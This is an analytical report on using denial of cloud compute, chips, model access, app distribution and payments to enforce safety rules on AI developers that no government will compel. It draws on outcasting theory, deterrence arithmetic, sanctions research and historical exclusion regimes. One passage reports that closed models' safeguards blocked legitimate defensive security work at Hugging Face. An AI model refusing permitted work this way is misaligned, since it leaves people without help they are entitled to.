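# Denying cloud, compute and model access as enforcement against rogue AI developers

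## What exclusion means and what AI developers depend on

Exclusion means enforcing a rule by refusing to deal with those who break it. In artificial intelligence (AI), a supplier would deny a developer goods, services or membership for violating a safety rule. For example, a cloud company might close the developer's account, or an app store might remove its product. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call the practice "outcasting" and find it throughout international law, which seldom has a police force to take stronger action. It interests people who work on AI governance for a similar reason. Even the largest AI companies depend on others for things they cannot make, which gives those suppliers some leverage over a developer when courts and regulators cannot or will not act.

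A developer is rogue if it breaks a stated AI safety rule or norm and no government with power over it will make it stop. A company that a regulator fines into compliance has broken the law but is not rogue, and its suppliers have little left to do. A developer whose models alarm people is not rogue either, unless it has breached something written down beforehand. The term does not imply malice. It also describes the developer rather than the product, so a company that followed every rule could still produce "rogue AI" in the usual sense of a system that escapes its makers' control.

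### The rules that exist

There are few rules for AI developers to break. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computing work. These developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

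Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish their own safety frameworks, in which each company commits to adding safeguards or holding back a model once tests show that it has a dangerous ability. A company can change its framework, but SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published version.

Much of this is about disclosure, so a developer could publish its framework, report every incident on time and still release a model that most experts think reckless, without breaching the two American statutes. Breaking a norm also doesn't distinguish a rogue developer when nearly every developer breaks it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column on the Chinese industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, of which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. That is changing. Tencent, for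 example, has issued an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of the most serious risks. Until recently, a supplier that refused to serve developers without such a report would have had very few customers in AI.

### Why a government may not compel

Sometimes no law applies. A firm that builds a harmful chatbot on another company's model uses far less than 10^25 FLOP for training and earns far less than $500 million, so most of the provisions above don't cover it.

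In other cases the developer's home country could act but chooses not to. On September 24, 2026, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", the US Department of Justice. Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). California and New York have passed AI laws despite this federal reluctance, but a state attorney general is a smaller obstacle to a very large company than a federal regulator would be.

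Developers abroad pose a different problem, because a state can rarely enforce its law on another state's territory. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European assets. The usual remedy is an agreement between governments, but the talks between the United States and China in the autumn of 2026 suggest that one is far off.

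Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Earlier that week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry described as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. The American side proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The state news agency Xinhua then listed eight results of the visit, which appear in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). One of them sets up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical, except that it uses the Trump administration's preferred term "super intelligence". Neither version requires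 anyone to take any action on a developer. The Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole, though some analysts thought the working-level contacts were worthwhile.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Thorbecke, China's official account had one line on AI, calling for it to stay "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing any. Bessent later said in a television interview that the two men had agreed that a human being must take part in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Even if his account is accurate, that understanding covers armed forces and would not restrict a company training a dangerous model. No published text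 on AI from either meeting binds the two governments or the developers under them.

A Chinese developer may still face compulsion from its own government. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a government policy framework of September 2026 added loss of human control to its list of risks. Beijing could turn out to enforce rules more strictly than Washington. The gap in enforcement arises when a developer breaks a rule that its own government does not share, or when that government sponsors the developer.

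### Five kinds of developer

A refusal harms some developers more than others. A small maker of consumer apps, such as AI companions, usually doesn't train large models. It builds its product on another company's model and sells it to phone users, so it has many suppliers and little leverage over any of them. A start-up that rents its compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) trains its own models, but on other companies' machines. A large developer with its own data centres already has its chips, so a refusal affects it mainly when it wants more of them or needs the next generation. A state-backed laboratory may have comparable facilities and a government willing to buy or build whatever suppliers withhold.

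An anonymous group that releases open weights is an unusual case because it needs suppliers only for the compute to train a model and somewhere to post the result. Once it publishes the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, anyone with the hardware can run the model and nobody can recall it. Suppliers then have no continuing service to cut off, and a regulator would not know whom to fine.

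### From chips to customers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sorts the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute, all of which require skilled people. It divides a system's life into development, when the developer designs, trains and refines a model, and deployment, when people use it. Different suppliers matter in each phase. A gatekeeper is a supplier whose refusal can stop or slow a developer, and a chokepoint is a stage of supply controlled by so few firms or states that their refusal is hard to get around.

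The chip supply chain has several chokepoints. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold on the open market, although Google and Amazon design their own and Huawei supplies the Chinese market. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

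As of November 2026, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under licence was the H200, a second-tier product. The evidence on how much this hurts China is mixed. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in Washington, which suggests that the restrictions do some harm. But Bessent, in an interview reported by AsiaOne, described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while Chinese firms build their own chips. He estimated that those firms were "probably many years behind", though he is an official with a policy to defend.

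Most developers rent time on such chips from compute providers rather than buying them. The three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold most of the market, but Oracle, specialists such as CoreWeave and many smaller companies might accept a customer those three had turned away. Cutting off a developer's access to rented compute therefore depends on these other providers checking their customers too.

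Developers that don't train their own large models depend on those that do. They typically have API access, which lets them use a model over the internet on its owner's servers, and the owner can end that access at any time. A few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, own the strongest models available this way. Open-weight models weaken these companies' position. Roytburg relates an example that Clément Delangue, who runs the model-hosting company Hugging Face, gave the UN Security Council in September 2026. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend the company against a hack, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Hugging Face was not being punished, but an excluded developer could also switch to an open model.

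Developers also depend on other companies to distribute their products and process payments. Apple and Google run the stores from which nearly all phone users outside China install their apps, so if both refuse an app, it stays off most phones. Visa and Mastercard carry most card payments outside China, and a seller reaches them through a bank or payment processor that can also drop it. The main public libraries for models and code are Hugging Face and Microsoft's GitHub. These are convenient, but developers can do without them more easily than app stores or card networks because they can share the files in other ways.

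Publishing at a leading machine-learning conference, such as NeurIPS or ICML, gives a laboratory prestige and helps it recruit. That prestige is concentrated in a few venues, but a laboratory doesn't need it to run a model.

### Why compute stands out

Compute has drawn more attention as a point of control than any of the other inputs. Sastry and colleagues give four properties that make it governable.

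Compute is detectable, because large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that their owner can keep from others, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. It is quantifiable, so outsiders can measure, report and verify how much a developer uses. Its supply is also concentrated, with a few actors dominating chip design, lithography and fabrication, and cannot expand quickly to meet new demand.

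A rough calculation shows how the properties work together. An H200 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a developer achieves 40% of that, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips working together. Assembling that many in secret would be hard, and few companies have that many to rent out.

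Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in compute controls. Better algorithms and hardware lower the amount of compute that a given ability requires, some narrow models could be dangerous at a small scale, and controls give their targets a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain. The paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone. Compute controls therefore largely miss the consumer-app maker, whose product may do harm with very little compute. App stores and card networks have more power over this developer than any chip company does.

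### Alone, together or under orders

A supplier acting alone needs only its own contract terms and the will to use them. It can cut off a developer within hours, but it cannot stop a competitor from taking the customer. Suppose each supplier would refuse a given developer with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Two suppliers would both refuse in 81% of cases, but ten would all refuse in only 35%. Real refusals are not independent. When one firm refuses, its rivals can gain the business it gave up, which makes them less likely to refuse, while a public scandal might push them all to refuse.

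Suppliers can close that gap by agreeing on whom to refuse. This requires them to agree on who broke which rule, based on evidence they all accept. They also run a legal risk, because competition law may forbid group boycotts, in which firms agree not to deal with a target.

Suppliers may also refuse because a government orders them to. A government may have considerable power over a developer's suppliers even if it has none over the developer, so such orders are consistent with defining a rogue developer as one that no government will compel. A recent American rule works this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it in November, with the stated aim of stopping companies from evading chip restrictions by renting the same chips in third countries.

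Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule works through the seller of the chips. Since November 19, 2026, anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips anywhere in the world has needed a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 such chips, far fewer than the 32,000 in the calculation above. The rule adds up data centres that share resources over a network, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites. Operators already serving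 such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule is strong evidence that a government can make foreign data centres restrict who uses their computing power. It is weaker evidence about enforcing safety, because it selects customers by where they are headquartered. Chinese laboratories need the same licence whether they are careful or reckless, while even a reckless American laboratory needs none. Governments not aligned with America have noticed how such measures might spread. At the Security Council in September, Roytburg reports, Pakistan warned that steps taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the 29-country AI organisation that China launched in July. The rule gives the complaint some force, because a Chinese developer could not escape it by making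 its models safer.

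## When the threat of exclusion deters

A company may obey a rule that no police force upholds if it expects others to stop dealing with it after a breach. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) built a theory of law enforcement on that observation in *Outcasting*, arguing that enforcement needs coercion but not violence, and that exclusion can be coercive enough. They were answering an old complaint that international law isn't real law because nobody can use force to uphold it. A legal system can also leave the exclusion to outsiders instead of its own officials. The World Trade Organization, for example, rules on whether a country has broken trade law but leaves the penalty to the country that complained, which may withdraw trade concessions from the offender up to a limit the organisation approves.

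Medieval Iceland had courts and a legislature but no army, sheriffs or public prosecutors. Its courts could declare a serious offender an outlaw, who lost his property and the right to live in the country, and anyone who sheltered an outlaw risked the same sentence. Few Icelanders could survive the harsh climate without their neighbours, so outlawry was a serious threat even without police. It also exposed offenders to violence, since anyone could kill a full outlaw without being punished, whereas AI suppliers would have to rely on exclusion alone.

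### Five design choices

Hathaway and Shapiro sort systems of exclusion by five choices. Exclusion is permissive if members may refuse the offender and mandatory if they must. It is adjudicated if a body whose decision binds the parties must first find a breach. It is in kind if members withhold the same sort of benefit the offender withheld from them, as when members of the Universal Postal Union stop exchanging mail with a country that obstructs theirs. It is proportional if the harm to the offender must match the harm it did. Finally, a system may let only the injured party refuse the offender, or it may bring in third parties unaffected by the breach.

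Two hypothetical bans show how the choices apply to AI. In one, several cloud companies each announce that they will close the account of any developer that releases a powerful model without a safety report. In the other, governments sign a treaty that sets up a body to rule on breaches and requires every member to stop exporting chips to an offending developer.

| Design choice | Voluntary cloud ban | Treaty-based chip ban |
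|---|---|---|
| Permissive or mandatory | Permissive | Mandatory for member states |
| Adjudicated or not | No, each company judges for itself | Yes, by the treaty body |
| In kind or not | No | No |
| Proportional or not | No, unless companies scale the penalty | Probably not, though the treaty could limit a ban's length |
| First parties only or third parties too | Third parties too | Third parties too |

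The chip ban has the same profile as the UN Security Council's sanctions on Libya in the 1990s. The cloud ban's combination is more unusual. The five choices allow 32 designs, and Hathaway and Shapiro found working examples of eight. Eight of the 32 involve third parties without adjudication, and they found only one of these in use, the convention on trade in endangered species, which is mandatory and proportional. Their survey was not exhaustive and covered treaties rather than commerce. But their explanation for why such designs are rare also applies to companies. When third parties punish on their own judgement, exclusion is more likely to spread and wreck the cooperation it should protect.

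The endangered-species convention works without a court because customs officers only have to check each shipment for a permit and stop it if there is none. A cloud company could similarly refuse very large training runs to any customer without a published safety framework. This check would leave little room for error or favouritism, but it would miss a developer that published a good framework and ignored it.

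Designers of exclusion systems also adapt them to the weaknesses they expect. If members would be harmed by refusing to deal with an offender, designers can make refusal mandatory. If members would welcome an excuse to refuse, designers can restrain them with adjudication or a proportionality rule. If the victim has too little leverage, third parties can join the exclusion. Investigators suspected Libya of a role in the bombing of two airliners, but sanctions by Britain, Chad and Niger alone would hardly have hurt it, so the Security Council required every UN member state to take part. A voluntary cloud ban also relies on third parties, but it cannot oblige them to join.

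### Why safety rules need a separate benefit

Safety is a public good, so if a developer prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including competitors that spent nothing on prevention. This rules out retaliation in kind. A government whose airline loses landing rights abroad can withdraw landing rights in return, but a developer cannot punish a reckless rival by skipping its own safety tests. That would add to the danger, and the rival would bear only a small part of it. Hathaway and Shapiro make the same point about human rights, where a government cannot sensibly respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens.

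Their solution, which they call a cross-countermeasure, is to withhold a different benefit. A country that persistently violates the European Convention on Human Rights can lose its membership of the Council of Europe and the political and economic ties that come with it. Where no suitable benefit existed, treaty drafters created one. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, may trade those chemicals with one another but not with outsiders, and an offender can lose this trading privilege. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers technical help to countries that accept its inspections, and it suspended that help to North Korea in June 1994. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so it evidently valued the weapon more than the help.

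Rented compute, chips, model access and card payments are already valuable to AI developers, and a supplier can withhold them from one customer while serving the rest. Their value varies by developer, however. A state-backed laboratory with its own data centre may have less to lose from exclusion than a start-up, which would put it closer to North Korea's position.

### Limits, and whether companies behave like states

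Hathaway and Shapiro admit that exclusion cannot do much to a target that already cooperates with nobody, and give Burma under its military junta as an example. Exclusion also depends on detecting breaches. Inspectors in port can see whether a tanker has the right equipment, but they have long struggled to trace an oil slick to the ship that caused it. Some AI rules are also easier to check than others. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety report, but outsiders may never learn that it dropped an inconvenient test.

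Powerful members are harder to exclude because everyone loses when they are gone. After Antigua won a trade case against the United States over internet gambling, an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year. By 2011 Antigua had not done so. The award was much smaller than Antigua had sought, and more than half of the country's imports came from the United States. A small compute provider would have similar trouble dropping its biggest customer. Microsoft, which also develops AI models, accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, according to CoreWeave's share prospectus.

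Those who exclude others also decide who belongs, and they can be suspected of doing so to serve their own interests. *Outcasting as Inclusion and Exclusion*, a reply on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, recalls that European jurists once defined the community of nations in European terms and used the definition to justify colonial rule. Pakistan's warning about "denial of technology" at the Security Council came from the same suspicion. This suspicion weakens deterrence, because a government that sees a safety ban as a foreign power play has a strong reason to help the excluded developer.

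Exclusion also works best when it doesn't require the target's cooperation. A supplier can close a cloud account or refuse to sell more chips on its own. But it can't stop a developer from using chips and model weights the developer already has, unless a court or a technical lock helps.

Hathaway and Shapiro wrote about states, and their theory may not carry over to companies. *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting*, a post on the blog Opinio Juris, raises this objection. It argues that codes of conduct and other informal rules would nearly all be permissive and unadjudicated, with informal penalties, and that stretching the theory to include them would complicate it for little gain.

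The objection is partly right, because exclusion is harder to organise against companies than against states. A developer can rent machines through a new subsidiary, whereas a state cannot easily change its identity. States can also agree by treaty to enforce a ban, but rival companies that make a similar agreement may be forming an illegal group boycott. However, exclusion can often do more damage to a company. A country under sanctions still has its farmland and tax revenue, while a start-up that loses its rented compute may have no working product the next day. Whether exclusion counts as law makes no difference to a developer deciding whether to risk it.

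### A condition for deterrence

Suppose a developer gains *b* by breaking a rule, for instance by releasing a model before finishing the required tests. Let *d* be the chance that suppliers detect the breach, *s* the chance that no adequate supplier then remains, and *L* the developer's loss if it is cut off. The breach brings in *b* for certain and costs *d* × *s* × *L* on average. A developer that cares only about its expected profit will obey if

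*d* × *s* × *L* > *b*.

If each of *n* suppliers refuses independently with probability *r*, and one holdout is enough to keep the developer running, then *s* = *r*^*n*.

As an illustration, suppose the early release is worth $400 million and losing all compute would cost $1 billion, so that *b* = 4 and *L* = 10 in units of $100 million. Let *d* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.9. With five suppliers, *s* is 0.59 and the expected penalty is 4.7, which is more than *b*, so the threat deters. Deterrence fails once there are seven suppliers, even though each is 90% likely to refuse. With eight, *s* is 0.43 and the penalty is 3.4. Better detection can make up for the larger market, since raising *d* from 0.8 to 0.94 is just enough to restore deterrence with eight suppliers.

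Only suppliers that could serve the developer count towards *n*. Most small providers couldn't supply a company that needs 32,000 advanced chips for a training run, so *n* may be three or four. For a company that needs a few dozen chips, *n* may be in the hundreds.

The condition also assumes that suppliers never exclude an innocent developer. If a careful developer still faces a chance *f* of a mistaken finding, it expects to lose *f* × *s* × *L* even when it obeys, and the condition becomes (*d* − *f*) × *s* × *L* > *b*. In the five-supplier case, an error rate of 15% reduces the effective penalty from 4.7 to 3.8, which is too low to deter. This is one argument for an appeal procedure. The American rule on remote access to chips applies to Chinese laboratories regardless of their safety records, so *d* and *f* are equal and the left-hand side of the formula is zero.

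The threat of exclusion may not deter some developers. A developer that believes a few months' lead will decide who dominates the industry could value *b* more than anything its suppliers can take away.

### Holdouts and shareholders

The formula *r*^*n* assumes that suppliers refuse independently. In practice they don't, and this can make a large difference. If half of all breaches cause a public scandal that makes every supplier refuse, and each supplier independently refuses with probability 0.8 after the other half, the average probability of refusal is still 0.9. But the probability that all eight suppliers refuse rises from 43% to 58%, and the expected penalty rises to 4.7. A shared source of information, such as a respected laboratory's test results, could have the same effect.

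But each refusal makes selling more tempting for the remaining suppliers, because the developer becomes more desperate and they can charge it more. The temptation is strongest for the last supplier. In the example, its service is worth up to $1 billion to the developer, and no competitor is left to bid the price down. Suppose this makes the last supplier only 50% likely to refuse, while the others stay at 90%. With five suppliers, the penalty drops from 4.7 to 2.6, and even with two it is just 3.6. Exclusion may therefore fail even in a market that seems concentrated enough for it, because one company sells after all the others have refused.

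Several of the most likely enforcers own part of the companies they would have to punish. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by November 2024. A year later, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion and $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

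These ties lower *r*. A supplier that owns 27% of a developer bears 27% of any fall in its value, so cutting off the developer in the example would cost the supplier $270 million on top of lost sales. Ownership has some advantages for safety, because a large shareholder may hear of a problem early and can press for a remedy in private, which might work better than closing an account. But other developers learn nothing from a private rebuke, and they have reason to doubt a threat that would cost the supplier so much to carry out.

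### Getting suppliers to refuse together

Economists have studied why self-interested people would punish an offender even at a loss to themselves. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) models a group that meets for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, members first vote on whom to expel and then choose whether to contribute to shared work. A member gives up *X* by contributing and loses *Y*, which is larger, by spending a round outside the group. The deterrence condition is easiest to meet in this model, where *d* and *s* both equal 1 because everyone sees every breach and an expelled member has nowhere else to go.

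A group can credibly threaten to expel a member who cheats, even though it would seem better off forgiving them and keeping their future contributions. The reasoning starts from the final round, when nobody will contribute because no punishment can follow. The group therefore loses nothing by expelling someone who cheated the round before, which makes the threat believable in the second-to-last round. In earlier rounds, the group would lose the cheat's contributions, but it also expels any member who fails to vote against a cheat, and each member would rather lose a colleague than be expelled.

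The model depends on two conditions that AI suppliers do not meet. First, an expulsion binds the whole group, whether it requires one vote, a majority or unanimity, so no member can keep trading with the expelled one. Second, the voters neither lose nor gain directly from an expulsion. Direct losses or gains make the arrangement break down, although a mild moral desire to punish wrongdoers can preserve it if the amounts are small. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen warn that their model does not fit an industry with a few competing sellers, because the remaining sellers usually benefit when one disappears. The problem there is to stop them from expelling firms that have done nothing wrong.

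Cloud companies face temptations to be lenient and to be harsh with AI developers. Google has a reason to be lenient with Anthropic because it rents compute to the company and owns part of it, but it also has a reason to be harsh because it sells competing models. If a rule relied on Google's judgement alone, people could suspect bias whichever way Google decided.

Punishing those who fail to punish is still a useful idea. Iceland punished people who sheltered outlaws, and a chip company could similarly refuse new chips to any cloud provider that serves a rogue developer. The provider would then have to weigh that developer's fees against its own supply of chips. The American rule on remote access already puts similar pressure on data-centre operators. The method is dangerous, though, because it can enforce almost any custom. In a numerical example by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, six people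 follow a harmful custom for fear of expulsion, and each ends up with 125 points instead of the 200 they would have earned without ostracism.

Greif's work on the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants in the Muslim Mediterranean, suggests another way to deal with holdouts. A merchant in Cairo who sent goods to an agent in Sicily couldn't see what they sold for, so the agent could easily cheat. Greif argued that the merchants formed a coalition whose members would never hire an agent who had cheated any of them. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) explain in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* that no merchant in Greif's model gains by hiring a known cheat. Such an agent has less future work to lose, so an employer must pay him more to keep him honest.

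Rogue developers don't have this drawback as customers. The merchant entrusted goods to the agent, but a cloud company can take payment in advance, and a developer that skipped a safety test will pay its bills as reliably as any other and may even pay more. Greif's mechanism would apply here only if the breach also made the developer a worse customer, for example because courts held suppliers liable for harm done with their machines.

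Historians also disagree about whether the coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie found that the traders used Jewish and Muslim courts and worked with outsiders, and argued that none of Greif's examples demonstrated a coalition. Greif (2012) defended his account in detail in *The Maghribi traders*. One of his examples is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem who was accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. Abūn complained in a letter that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been", and although he later cleared his name, he had little success in rebuilding his network. In a later version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders belonged to a web of trusted associates, though not an exclusive one. Both sides now agree that reputation and courts each had a role, and Greif adds that courts strengthened the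 effect of reputation by defining and publicising misconduct. The traders are therefore weak evidence that exclusion can work without any public authority, but Abūn's case suggests that an unproven accusation can do lasting harm.

### Why a permanent ban may fail

Permanent exclusion is a heavier penalty and so raises *L*, but it can undermine deterrence by discouraging people from reporting offences, as Ali and Miller (2016) show in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol work together in pairs, and nobody sees what happens between the other two. A person who makes effort *a* lowers their own payoff by *a*² and raises their partner's by *a* + *a*². Two people who both make this effort therefore gain *a* each, while someone who shirks when their partner works gains *a* + *a*².

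In units where the fear of losing one partner sustains an effort of 1, the fear of losing both would sustain an effort of 2 if everyone had to reveal everything. If Ann cheats Bob and he tells Carol, they shun Ann for ever. Bob and Carol then have only each other to lose, so their effort drops to 1, which is worth 2 to him including future meetings. If he keeps quiet, Carol will still work at 2, and he can cheat her for an immediate 2 + 4 = 6, so he doesn't tell her. Ann can predict this, so the threat of a permanent group punishment achieves no more than Bob could by himself.

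Readmitting offenders after a time can solve the problem. If Bob expects to work with Ann again, he has more to lose by cheating Carol and a better reason to tell the truth. Ali and Miller prove that temporary exclusion does better than permanent when people are patient enough or the group is large enough. *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, a psychology experiment, offers some support for readmission. Participants used gossip to avoid selfish members, who became more cooperative after being shunned.

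A cloud company that discovers a breach may keep quiet because reporting it could permanently lose the company a customer. This motive is simpler than Bob's, which doesn't exactly apply because the company is not usually the victim. A six-month suspension would cost the company less and might make it more willing to report the breach. In the five-supplier example, *L* has to stay above 8.5 when *d* is 0.8. If shorter bans raised *d* to 0.95, *L* would only need to be just over 7.1.

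### Chokepoints and the states that control them

All these difficulties shrink when the developer depends on a single supplier. Then *s* is that supplier's probability of refusing, and no holdout can undercut its refusal. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why such dependence is common. Global networks for finance and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect").

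In AI, control of a hub can therefore raise both *d* and *s*. A government that requires chip companies or cloud providers to report on their customers learns who is training large models, and can then order those companies to stop serving a particular developer. An order also binds suppliers that are reluctant to act on their own. Nvidia might hesitate to cut off Anthropic, in which it is a prospective investor, but it could not lawfully ignore a ban.

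The power then belongs to the state, which may want to use it for trade or military advantage as well as safety. Farrell and Newman also expect states that fear a chokepoint to try to reduce their dependence on it. China's effort to build its own AI chips fits that prediction. If it succeeds, *L* will fall for Chinese developers, and a later threat to withhold American chips over a safety breach will deter them less.

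## How earlier exclusion regimes performed

Governments, banks and internet companies have been excluding offenders for decades, and in several cases researchers measured the effects. None of the targets was an AI developer, but some depended on the same kinds of supplier, such as hosting companies and app stores. The cases below cover states first, then companies and websites, where the parallel with AI is closer.

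### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol's members phased in a ban on trading ozone-damaging chemicals with non-members. They stopped importing the main ones from non-members in January 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. Later provisions extended the import ban to goods containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Such bans are meant to give countries a reason to join and to keep non-members from enjoying the environmental gains without making any effort, according to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note written for negotiators of a plastics treaty.

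The treaty started with 46 countries, including all the major producers, and reached universal ratification in 2009, according to Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. In a book-length study of the trade measures, Duncan Brack concluded that they contributed significantly to this success. But nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the trade measures from that of other inducements. Rich members also paid developing countries to switch, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell.

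Most outsiders adapted by joining the treaty, which was the aim. Smugglers adapted too, and Brack was already describing an illegal trade in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1990s. In 2019 atmospheric scientists traced much of a rise in emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 to eastern China. China had been a party for decades, so a ban on trade with outsiders did not protect against cheating by factories in member countries.

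A similar ban on AI chips would start from a weaker position. The ozone treaty included all the big producers from the beginning, which left outsiders few places to buy. An AI treaty that lacked either the United States or China would leave a large producer outside. But the ozone treaty's exemption for countries that comply without joining is worth copying. Under the treaty text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members may trade with a non-party if they find it in full compliance with the controls and it has submitted data to prove it.

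### Economic sanctions

Economic sanctions are the most studied form of exclusion. One or more governments withdraw trade, finance or aid from a country until it changes its behaviour. *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues) counts 1,547 cases between 1950 and 2023. The number judged successful depends heavily on who assesses them.

The best-known estimate of how often sanctions succeed comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sender wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted the case as a success if the product was 9 or more. The 1990 edition counted 40 successes in 115 cases. The 2007 edition, written with Barbara Oegg, counted 70 in 204, or 34%.

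In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 reported successes and accepted only five. He argued that force or the threat of it had decided 18 of the others. In eight, he found no evidence that the target had conceded anything. Six were trade disputes, which he did not regard as sanctions, and three were too unclear to classify. By his count, sanctions succeeded in less than 5% of all the cases, including those already recorded as failures.

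Elliott replied that Pape's standard was too strict, because governments often combine sanctions with other pressure and sanctions can still deserve part of the credit. The two sides agree on much of the history but disagree about whether sanctions must work alone to count as a success. Both standards matter for AI. If suppliers deny access because no government will act, Pape's stricter test is more relevant, since no army or court would back the refusal. However, his test excludes trade disputes, which may resemble a quarrel between a cloud company and its customer more than a war does.

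Newer datasets contain many more cases, but they have not settled the argument. The Global Sanctions Data Base grades outcomes mainly from official statements and press reports. Governments have reasons to call their own sanctions a success, and a larger sample doesn't remove that problem.

Targets of sanctions adapt mostly by trading with someone else. After 2022, Russia sold more of its oil to India and China. Countries that impose sanctions also struggle to act together. Sabatini and Isard (2025) describe how policymakers and businesses struggle to coordinate sanctions when several jurisdictions impose them under different rules.

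The 2007 edition's breakdown by goal may be more useful for AI than the overall success rate. Sanctions seeking a modest policy change succeeded in 51% of episodes, compared with 31% for those seeking to change or democratize a regime. By analogy, suppliers would have a better chance of getting a developer to run a missing safety test than of getting it to abandon its best model.

### The grey list

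The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses in their controls. Banks and investors are not required to stop doing business with listed countries, but some do, often because customers there cost more to check and carry more risk. The FATF publishes the judgement and leaves any exclusion to banks and investors, much as an independent body ruling on AI developers would leave it to suppliers.

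Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. A more recent study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. It also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when a listing was published, a moment when little else about a country changes. The two studies differ in data and method, and the second estimate is at most about a third of the first, but both found that inflows fell after listing even though listing does not require anyone to withdraw capital.

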